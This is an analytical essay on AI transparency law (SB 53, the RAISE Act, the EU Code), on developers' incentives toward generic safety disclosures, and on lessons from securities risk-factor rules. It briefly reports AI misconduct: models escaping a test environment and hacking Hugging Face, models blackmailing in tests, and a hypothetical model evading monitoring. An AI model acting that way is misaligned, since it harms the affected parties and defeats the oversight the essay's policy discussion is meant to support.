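In the earlier two-developer game, each company chose whether to publish. Suppose the law now requires every developer to publish, but each can still choose between specific and generic wording. A developer that writes specifically while its rivals stay generic loses 5 (again an illustrative number), because the headlines quote only its failures. A developer that writes generically loses nothing. Any company that expects generic rivals will therefore write generically too. Every company complies with the law, but the first-mover penalty now falls on the first company to use numbers rather than the first to publish.

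Now suppose the state can fine generic wording. As in the earlier game, the expected fine matters, and here it must exceed 5. If the state catches one case in ten, the fine must exceed 50, or $50 million if each unit is worth $1 million, but SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. At the same odds, the capped fine would change the choice only if being specific cost less than $100,000. The odds may be lower than one in ten. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that the Act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

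SB 53 is weaker than this example in another way. Generic text that is true and covers the required topics probably violates nothing, so the chance of a fine is close to zero and raising the maximum wouldn't help. But the fine for false statements is a risk for a company that writes specifically. If a precise claim carries a 10% chance of a dispute that ends in a fine of 10, the expected cost of being specific rises from 5 to 6.

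Developers could escape this trap if each expected the others to be specific, just as they could escape mutual silence in the earlier game. But companies would find it harder to trust each other to keep to this norm, because judging whether a report is specific takes an expert reader, whereas anyone can see whether a rival has published one.

Even a duty to publish numbers may not remove the penalty. The Clery Act, a US federal law, requires about 6,600 colleges and universities to publish crime statistics. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that a college that polices its campus more and encourages students to report crimes will have more crimes to report, so "virtuous colleges look dangerous". They inferred this from incentives and did not measure it, but the same logic applies to AI. A developer that spends twice as long looking for deception in its model will probably find more of it, and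 a reader who compares two published counts may pick the company that searched less.

### Who should write the standards?

Legislators could respond by specifying what a framework must contain and which tests a developer must run. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, opposes this, though he favors disclosure. In *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposed a federal law that would require frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and mitigate severe risks, in return for which states would have to hold off on several types of AI law for three years. Ball argued that prescriptive rules on mitigation are "likely to cause more problems than they solve", because nobody yet knows how, when or to what extent the risks will appear. He wants developers to choose their own methods and disclose them publicly.

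The speed of AI development supports this argument. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that laws like a California measure on independent testing become outdated almost immediately. If a legislature had required companies in 2024 to report scores on a particular benchmark, they might still be reporting them long after every new model could pass.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who criticize mandated disclosure, also give evidence that official wording can mislead readers. European guidelines used the word "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of people taking a medicine. On average, patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%.

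Gallagher concedes that Ball is "probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards" but objects to letting companies write them instead, citing several cases in which, by The Midas Project's account, developers evaded or ignored their own rules. Gallagher argues that auditors alone wouldn't solve this. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. Gallagher prefers an independent standard setter, like the one that writes American accounting rules.

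Ball is closer to this position than the exchange suggests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, overseen by government, certify developers that opt in, and that those developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the law should make outside scrutiny compulsory.

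Ball's argument is also much stronger for methods than for results. Rapid change is a good reason to keep the names of tests out of a statute, but it does little to justify letting a company withhold the score, the number of attempts and the threshold it had set in advance for a test it has already run. A law could let developers choose their tests and still require them to disclose those three facts.

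### Longer, more alike and easier to keep

If the critics are right, the documents should contain less information without getting shorter. The Institute for Free Speech's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), a summary of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's article, noted that disclosure incentives encourage excess. Omitting a required topic can break the law, but adding an unnecessary paragraph almost never does. Frameworks and reports should therefore grow as lawyers add general descriptions and caveats, leaving fewer test results per page.

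The documents should also become more alike. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to share similar formal structures while their practices varied widely. The wording might still differ. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite surveys that found 945 versions of the Miranda warning, which American police give to suspects, across 638 jurisdictions. A better test of boilerplate than similar wording is whether two developers could swap frameworks, change the company names, and still have accurate documents.

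If mandates produce minimal documents, we would expect promises to weaken, with the companies that once promised the most retreating towards the minimum. Anthropic's policy already seems to fit, since the February 2026 version dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't follow in practice.

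Anthropic made that retreat in its voluntary document, which the critics' theory doesn't easily explain. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, telling TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If legal exposure were the main cause, promises should weaken mostly in documents that a state can enforce. If voluntary documents weaken as well, competition is the likelier explanation, and repealing the laws wouldn't bring the old promises back.

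## Whether the floor binds every competitor

If competition pushes developers to retreat from their promises, a legal floor helps only if it also binds the competitors they worry about. In the earlier two-developer game, publishing an unflattering finding was the better choice only if the rival was more than about 71% likely to publish too. With many rivals, the same payoffs would require the floor to cover more than about 71% of the competition. That percentage comes from invented payoffs, but with any payoffs of this shape, a large enough gap in coverage brings back the first-mover penalty.

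Rivals also don't count equally. The ones that matter most are those that customers, journalists and legislators would compare with the developer that published.

### Who meets California's tests

SB 53's heavier duties apply to a company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Outsiders can usually check the revenue of a listed company. Compute is harder to check because developers seldom publish it.

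CSIS concluded that the law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. It relied on May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which put three models above the compute line: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number of companies is almost certainly higher. Anthropic has no model on the list, yet it published a framework expressly to comply with SB 53. The Act also counts the computing a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outside estimates can easily miss. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta far exceed the revenue threshold, and Google, at least, has probably passed the compute test too.

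California keeps no public register of covered developers, and the Act doesn't require developers to declare that they are covered. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. New York's filing requirement will at least give officials there a list of covered developers.

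Legislators left cheaper models out on purpose. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need a further law. An earlier version of New York's bill would have covered some distilled models (small models trained on the outputs of larger ones) that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this provision because of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just shown how much a cheap model could do. The final text omits the provision. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. By Epoch's estimates, three models were above California's threshold and about fifteen more were above the EU's. The EU's AI Office can also designate models below its threshold as subject to these duties.

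### Who signed in Europe

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, published on 1 August 2025, had some 26 names, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed one chapter. The leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were all still on it.

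xAI's partial signature matters less than it might seem. The company called parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But the chapter it did sign is the one that contains the framework, the Model Report and the incident reports. On severe risks, xAI has accepted the same commitments as OpenAI.

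Meta's refusal to sign the EU code of practice leaves a larger gap. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. The AI Act still binds Meta, but the company can choose how to show compliance, so it may never send the AI Office anything like the random samples from each test that the Code calls for.

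| Developer | SB 53's duties for large developers | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on public estimates | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Yes, by its own conduct | Signed in full |
| xAI | Yes, on public estimates | Safety and Security chapter only |
| Google | Very likely; compute not public | Signed in full |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Pass on revenue; compute not public | Signed in full |
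| Meta | Passes on revenue; compute not public | Refused |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | No model above the line on May 2026 estimates | Not signed |

### Chinese developers of open-weight models

The leading Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or open models, so a Chinese developer that crossed the compute line would owe the same documents as OpenAI, but it might not produce them. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called Chinese companies "unlikely to abide by US state laws" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane was arguing for lighter state rules and had reason to stress this, but the point is hard to dispute. California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with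 no assets in the state, and customers who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them without the developer's cooperation.

Europe has more leverage, since its regulators can restrict a model's access to the market. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains that open models are exempt from some of the AI Act's duties only if they pose no systemic risk, so the most advanced Chinese models must meet all of them. Chinese developers also stayed out of a separate European code on labeling AI-generated content, which about 190 organizations, including Meta, had signed. According to the article, signing could prompt Beijing to restrict exports of their best models' weights, while staying out means costlier compliance and no say in the rules.

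Customers are moving to these developers anyway. Huxiu reports that Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it switched from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. Price drove both moves, so they show that customers can switch to developers the floor doesn't cover. A customer leaving because of something in a system card would be stronger evidence.

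The gap probably matters less for bad publicity. When Fortune listed blackmail rates for five companies' models in 2025, four of the five were American companies that SB 53 now covers or very likely covers. Most of the companies a developer would be compared with in headlines are therefore under the same law, which is not true of its competitors for price-sensitive customers.

### A floor for documents or a floor for findings

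Even a floor that covered every developer might only require documents. Each developer would have to publish a framework and a report but could decide what to look for. A floor for findings would make every developer run comparable tests and report the bad results. The difference matters because the first-mover penalty comes mostly from disclosing findings. Anthropic was criticized in May 2025 for its accounts of particular tests, while hardly anyone has attacked a developer for having a safety framework.

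SB 53 sets the first kind of floor. A framework must describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the transparency report must summarize the assessments "conducted pursuant to the large frontier developer's frontier AI framework", so the developer's own framework determines what it later has to report. Suppose one company's framework commits it to a single biology test, which its model passes, while another's commits it to twenty tests, of which its model fails four. Both companies comply by summarizing the tests they ran, but only the second has to report failures.

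The Act has one provision that could lead to common tests. A framework must cover how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body agreed on a set of tests, this requirement would put some pressure on developers to adopt them. But a developer only has to describe its approach, and on a plain reading it could say that it is waiting for the standards to mature. New York requires more detail on the same topics but also lets developers choose their tests.

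The document floor also adds less than it might appear to, because much of it already existed. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, which called on them to write and publish safety frameworks. Companies differed much more in the testing they reported. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. The statutes don't directly close that gap, because a company that does little testing can write a framework that calls for little.

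The EU Code comes closer to a floor for findings. It requires companies to provide all the evaluation results relevant to a model's risks, and to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find suitable evaluators. Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS describes as recently approved, makes outside evaluation compulsory. But these rules mostly govern who checks the results, so two companies could satisfy them with tests that outsiders can't compare.

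### How long the floor might last

A developer deciding how much to invest in disclosure must also guess whether its rivals will still have the same duty in two years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order doesn't repeal a state statute, so the task force would need to persuade judges. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since the order, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

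Congress could preempt the state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that it replace existing and future state AI laws with a light-touch national framework, though Congress had dropped a ten-year moratorium on such laws the year before. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year preemption, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have required audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). If the requirement covered only those four companies, it would have missed Meta and Microsoft. House Democrats rejected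 the draft within hours.

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July as a stand-alone bill drawn from that broader draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Preemption of this kind could set a higher floor than the states do, since neither California nor New York requires audits. Freezing state laws without replacing them would remove the floor.

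Neither had happened by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the state patchwork will survive, but they think a federal standard is now possible.

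Meanwhile, the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 framework lets participating companies give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These arrangements are the closest the United States comes to a common set of findings, because one evaluator can run the same tests on several companies' models. But companies can decline to take part, and the framework doesn't require anyone to publish results.

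In September, technology executives also signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). A legal floor was meant to solve the problem that a company can abandon such a promise as soon as a rival does.

### OpenAI asks for a higher floor

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without triggering any duty under the Act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, called OpenAI the first major lab to seek changes to the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct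 that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

A year earlier, OpenAI had asked for nearly the opposite. In his letter, Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Since most disclosures under the Code go to officials, signatories could have avoided publishing much of what SB 53 now makes public. The letter didn't name the bill, and the Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance on it from OpenAI in late 2025. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill.

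OpenAI says it wants to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". This can be read as an argument for holding every competitor to the same minimum standard. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and had delayed its research at great cost. A rival that skips them can move faster, and a legal duty would take that advantage away.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties would raise costs for independent developers and newer companies, giving established ones a regulatory "moat". OpenAI's 2025 letter had itself urged California to exempt smaller developers from burdens that larger companies could bear more easily. Kimura thought the rules could favor OpenAI and still be necessary.

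How much a monitoring duty would shield established companies from competition depends on which developers legislators apply it to. If it fell only on large developers, the companies paying for it would be Google, Anthropic, xAI and probably Meta, which can afford it. If it fell on every frontier developer, it would also reach a well-funded startup that trains above 10^26 operations with little revenue, and the cost would weigh most on that company. OpenAI's post refers to "frontier models" without distinguishing large developers from other frontier developers.

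The request came ten days before the legislature's session ended, leaving California little time to act. It was also narrow, covering the kind of break-in OpenAI had just disclosed. As worded, it would make developers watch for such conduct without requiring them to publish what they found.

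## What securities law did to the words companies publish

A rule that binds every competitor still helps only if companies write something informative. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is a short time to judge whether they do. US securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, has a longer record. American companies described their risks voluntarily for ten years, with some legal encouragement, before the government required it, so researchers can compare what the same companies wrote under both systems.

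Risk factors are the part of a company's annual report that lists what could harm its business, such as a supplier failing or hackers stealing customer data. They resemble safety frameworks because both are mostly prose about things that may never happen, written by companies that have lawyers and would prefer to look safe.

### A reward, then a requirement

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in December 1995 because it worried that shareholder lawsuits were discouraging managers from sharing forecasts. The Act created a safe harbor, which protected a company from liability for a forecast if the company accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might make it wrong. Companies were not required to write these warnings.

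The protection depended largely on whether a company's warnings were "meaningful". The congressional report on the bill stated that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice", and judges took this fairly seriously, according to *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014). Courts refused protection when warnings were cursory, stayed the same while the risks changed, or were too cryptic for an average investor. But a company didn't have to list every risk, or even the one that eventually made its forecast wrong.

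In December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, began requiring most public companies to include risk factors in their annual reports and update them quarterly if the risks changed materially. Smaller companies could leave them out. The SEC didn't prescribe particular risks, but it told companies to use plain English and avoid risks that could affect any company. The safe harbor stayed in place.

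SB 53 is much closer to the 2005 rule than to the 1995 one. It sets the topics and lets the company decide what to say about them, and it offers no legal protection for a good warning. Its good-faith exception protects honest and reasonable mistakes, however much or little else the developer has disclosed.

### The companies that had kept quiet

The same paper's main study examines the closest precedent for what California and New York are attempting. Karen Nelson, an accounting scholar, and Adam Pritchard, a law professor, asked whether the 2005 requirement changed what companies wrote, and whether the change depended on how much they had written before. The study was published in a journal as Nelson and Pritchard (2016), but the figures below come from the 2014 working paper.

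They reasoned that companies at risk of a lawsuit had a reason to use the safe harbor, while companies unlikely to be sued did not. They estimated each company's yearly chance of facing a securities class action from factors including its size, share returns and trading volume. That chance averaged about 13% in the top tenth of companies and under 1% in the sixth tenth. They then drew a random sample of 181 companies that had been in the top tenth at least once between 1996 and 2004, and 112 that had never risen above the sixth, and followed both groups through 2010.

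Nelson and Pritchard counted the words in each annual report's risk factors and measured how much of the text the company had copied from the year before. They also scored its readability with the Fog index, which uses sentence length and long words to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs.

The copying measure lists every run of three consecutive words in each year's text, then divides the number of runs the two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. Identical texts score 1. The invented sentences "the model passed every safety test" and "the model failed every safety test" share one of seven runs and score 0.14. In a 6,000-word section, however, changing "passed" to "failed" would alter three runs and leave the score at about 0.999, so the measure can show that a company rewrote its text but not whether it changed anything important.

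| Median company | Unlikely to be sued, 1996–2004 | Unlikely to be sued, 2005–2010 | Likely to be sued, 1996–2004 | Likely to be sued, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of risk factors (converted from logarithms) | about 240 | about 2,600 | about 2,250 | about 5,400 |
| Overlap with the previous year's text | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Years of schooling needed to read it | 23.0 | 20.9 | 21.4 | 21.7 |

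The companies that had kept quiet caught up, at least partly. Their median risk section grew roughly tenfold and became easier to read, although it still required 20.9 years of schooling, about the level of a doctorate. After adjusting for company size, the length of other parts of the report and similar factors, lawsuit-prone companies wrote about 3.7 times as much as the others before the requirement and about twice as much after it.

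Companies wrote original text in 2005, when they had to add new sections, and then mostly copied it in later years. The overlap between a company's text in consecutive years dropped sharply that year and then quickly returned to its old level. For scale, two different companies' risk factors typically have an overlap of about 0.02.

Among companies that already disclosed, the median section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, and it didn't shrink towards the minimum when one took effect. Readability got slightly worse. These companies may have slipped on repetition, since their median overlap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. The published abstract attributes the narrowing gap to improvement by the companies at low risk of lawsuits. That explanation fits length and readability, but the gap in repetition seems to have closed at least partly because the lawsuit-prone companies repeated themselves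 more. Some of the added repetition may come from longer documents, because a year's news changes a smaller share of them.

### How informative the text was

Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether companies with longer risk factors had riskier shares over the following year. They measured risk by beta, which is how strongly a share moves with the whole market, and by the size of the share's swings specific to the company.

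While risk sections were voluntary, longer ones from companies likely to be sued predicted higher beta and larger company-specific swings in stock price. For companies unlikely to be sued, length had no link to beta, and longer sections went with smaller swings, so investors would have done better to ignore them. After 2005, longer sections predicted larger company-specific swings in both groups, but neither group's text significantly predicted beta.

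According to the paper's abstract, lawsuit-prone companies' risk factors were significantly more informative than other companies' under the voluntary system "but not when disclosure is mandatory". This compares the two groups and doesn't mean that the requirement ruined the text of companies that were already disclosing. The link between their text and beta did fade, but its link to company-specific swings looks stronger after 2005, and the other companies' text went from misleading to somewhat useful.

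The study covers only 293 companies, and the requirement applied to nearly every large company at once, so the study has no comparable group whose disclosure stayed voluntary. The years after 2005 also include the financial crisis. The measures of repetition and readability added nothing to the forecasts of share risk, which suggests either that boilerplate matters less than critics think or that these are poor measures of it. I lean towards the second explanation, given the "passed" and "failed" problem.

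If the study's findings carry over to AI, developers who published little will write much more, then copy that text into later documents. The findings are less reassuring about developers who already published a lot. In securities law, the companies that had disclosed the most could still gain from the safe harbor, and they kept adding text when their risk of a lawsuit rose. Anthropic gets no such protection for a system card that goes beyond the statute, so its reasons for writing one are mostly reputational.

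The safe harbor may also have encouraged other kinds of disclosure. HKUST (2022), a summary of research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that companies which had avoided risk factors before 2005 issued more forward-looking statements afterwards. The researchers attribute this to managers seeing less risk of being sued over such statements. If they are right, requiring companies to publish warnings made them more willing to discuss the future, because the warnings protected them from lawsuits.

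### Generic sentences in informative documents

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked whether compulsory risk factors carry information across the market. For *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, they studied 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008. The average risk section had 4,902 words, about 11% of the report. They counted more than 300 risk-related key words and sorted them into financial, tax, legal, market-wide and company-specific risks.

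Companies with more debt devoted more of their text to financial risk, and companies whose shares moved more with the market devoted more to market-wide risk. Companies that wrote more than their circumstances predicted had riskier shares over the next year. An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure was associated with a 2.5% higher beta and 1.9% larger price swings. Share prices also tended to fall around the filing date when the section was unexpectedly long, which suggests that at least some investors read it.

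These effects are small, and plenty of the prose in filings is still empty. Campbell and colleagues quote a 2009 filing in which the gunmaker Remington warned investors about "weather and other Acts of God". They also quote a securities lawyer who summarized what risk factors tell investors as "Seriously–anything can happen." Companies had no duty to estimate how likely a risk was or how much it would cost.

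Both findings probably hold because risky companies have more to list, so longer disclosures signal more risk even when the sentences are boilerplate. That doesn't help much with AI. A weak signal can be useful to someone comparing 9,000 annual reports, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and word counts shouldn't be used to judge which one has the most dangerous model.

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific companies' risk sections were. They used software to count names of people, places and organizations, plus dates, times, percentages and sums of money, as a share of all words in the section. "We depend on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than "we depend on one supplier". To check the measure, they had accounting students rate 95 sections by hand, and the ratings agreed moderately well with the software (a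 correlation of 0.51).

In 14,865 annual reports filed between 2006 and 2011, about 5% of words were specific in this sense. A more specific section went with a larger price movement, up or down, in the three days around filing. A typical difference in specificity went with a difference of about 0.08 percentage points in that movement, which averaged 4%. Sums of money and dates had the strongest association. Hope and colleagues also matched each company's 2006 specificity to its filings from 2001 to 2004, when the section wasn't compulsory, and the association disappeared. This makes it less likely that companies that write more specifically simply have more volatile shares.

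Analysts at Morgan Stanley have to give an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each share. A wide gap between the two should mean that the analyst expects the price to be hard to predict. In a sample of 627 company-years, the gap helped predict later surprises only for companies whose risk-factor disclosures were specific.

The most relevant result for AI is that companies that spent more on research and development, and so had more to lose from telling competitors things, wrote less specific risk factors. The market's reaction to specific wording also appeared only among companies that reported no research spending, which made up at least half the sample. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for trading volume but not for prices. Frontier AI developers are among the most research-intensive companies in the world, so this evidence suggests they would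 be vaguer than average when a rule lets them choose.

Specific wording needn't alarm readers, however. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about a risk's causes, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. Being specific about consequences did not have this benefit. A system card that explains why a model misbehaved might therefore do its developer less harm than one that only describes the blackmail. This is a guess, since readers of system cards aren't deciding whether to invest.

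### Longer every year

The Nelson and Pritchard study suggests that disclosure improved at the companies that had disclosed the least. But *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), which covers the whole market over a longer period, found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read between 1996 and 2013, and contained more boilerplate.

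They used a statistical technique that sorts text into topics by which words tend to appear together. Of the 150 major topics it produced, three account for virtually all the growth, according to *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a summary of the research for a Columbia Law School blog. All three reflect new rules on fair-value accounting, internal financial controls and risk factors. Hope and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale. Companies added specific words each year but added other words faster.

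Miller (2017), in a published discussion of the study, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any one of its findings because the study takes such a high-level view. That seems fair, since a longer and more repetitive report can still contain more facts than the one it replaced, and 2,600 words of mediocre risk factors are probably better than 240. But critics predict that a mandate will make AI documents longer while diluting them, and this has already happened once, to company reports under securities law.

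The SEC has tried to correct this. Since 2020 a company whose risk factors exceed 15 pages has had to add a summary of no more than two pages, and it must put generic risks at the end under their own heading. The SEC has since begun planning a wider rewrite. Its spring 2025 agenda listed a project to "rationalize" disclosure practices, and in January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for public comment on Regulation S-K, the rulebook that contains the risk-factor requirement. He said he wanted companies to disclose what is material without being forced to disclose what isn't. Twenty years after the requirement was introduced, the SEC is still adjusting how companies meet it, and New York's new office could use its rule-making power in much the same way.

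### What a changed sentence gives away

Repeated text is useful only because it makes changes stand out. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared US companies' quarterly and annual filings with their own earlier ones. It found that buying shares in companies that had barely changed their wording, and betting against those that had changed it a lot, would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what ordinary risk would explain.

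Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, profitability and bankruptcies. In the working-paper version, Cohen and colleagues add that changes to risk factors, litigation passages and language about the chief executive or chief financial officer were especially informative. A plausible explanation is that copying old text is easier than rewriting it, so a company that rewrites a paragraph usually has a reason.

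Surprisingly, investors seemed not to notice the changed filings. Share prices didn't react when the filings appeared, and drifted only later. Investors may have stopped comparing annual reports because the reports had grown so long. They were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* Other evidence suggests that investors do react. Campbell and colleagues found a reaction around the filing date, and *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors mid-year had lower returns around the filing than companies that didn't. An update in a short quarterly report is easier to spot than an altered sentence in a long annual one, which might explain the difference.

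This is probably the most encouraging finding for AI disclosure. Even a bland framework can be informative if someone compares this year's version with last year's, and with so few developers, that would take an afternoon. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to publish a justification for material changes, but it doesn't require them to publish a marked-up comparison. Transparency reports on different models also lack the year-to-year continuity that such comparisons need.

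### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Under securities law, a vague warning that something *could* happen can be false if the company knows it already has happened. This is one exception to the argument by critics of SB 53 that nobody can disprove a vague sentence.

According to a shareholder complaint, Google discovered in March 2018 that a bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. The complaint described an internal memo warning that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators and could put Google in the spotlight alongside Facebook or instead of it. Facebook was then in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had misused its users' data. The memo is a clear description of the first-mover penalty. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk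 factors had not materially changed.

A trial judge dismissed the shareholders' case. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived much of it. The court reasoned that a warning that describes events only as possible can mislead investors if some of them have already occurred. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million.

Facebook's 2016 annual report warned that people could gain improper access to user data, although the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 for presenting the risk as hypothetical. In a separate shareholder lawsuit, the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook didn't yet know that the misuse would hurt its business. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without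 deciding the question. Courts in other circuits can therefore disagree, and the Sixth Circuit had taken a narrower view in a 2015 case against Yum! Brands.

The SEC extended the idea to cyberattacks in October 2024, when it settled with four companies that hackers had reached through compromised SolarWinds software. Unisys paid $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical despite knowing of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. Check Point paid $995,000 for describing the risk in generic terms when it knew about its own breach. Avaya and Mimecast paid about $1 million each for playing down what the hackers had taken. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They warned that companies would fill their risk factors with trivial incidents for fear of being second-guessed, producing more boilerplate.

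SB 53 does not explicitly bar developers from describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, but its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could support such a rule. If a developer's framework warns that "future models could attempt to evade monitoring" when its staff have already watched the current model do so, the warning is a half-truth under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. On that reading, a developer would have to rewrite a generic warning once the event occurred, or risk a lawsuit.

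The rule works only if somebody finds out that the event had already happened, which in Google's case took a newspaper investigation. A company can also easily protect itself by writing that it "has experienced and may continue to experience" incidents, which is true but gives the reader almost no information.

### What AI law lacks

Risk factors became somewhat informative in a system with several supports that California's and New York's laws don't have.

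The largest difference between securities law and SB 53 is probably private lawsuits. Anyone who bought shares at a price inflated by a misleading statement can sue, and lawyers will often take the case for a share of the winnings. SB 53 allows no such suits, and Alphabet's settlement was 350 times the law's maximum fine. Shareholders sometimes sue over vague disclosures. Hope and colleagues note a 2015 suit that accused the furniture retailer Wayfair of failing to name its competitor Overstock in its risk factors. An AI developer that writes generically faces much less legal risk.

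The SEC also reviews these documents and sends companies comments. One of its reviewers told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that a risk factor in its 2009 report was "too broad and generic", and that it wasn't apparent why the risk would be unique to the company. These letters can be used as evidence in lawsuits. Investors suing Credit Suisse over its exposure to mortgage-backed securities relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticized its annual report, including the risk factors, and the bank settled for $70 million in 2011. New York's office may come to review and comment on AI companies' documents in the same way, although the amended RAISE Act doesn't require it to.

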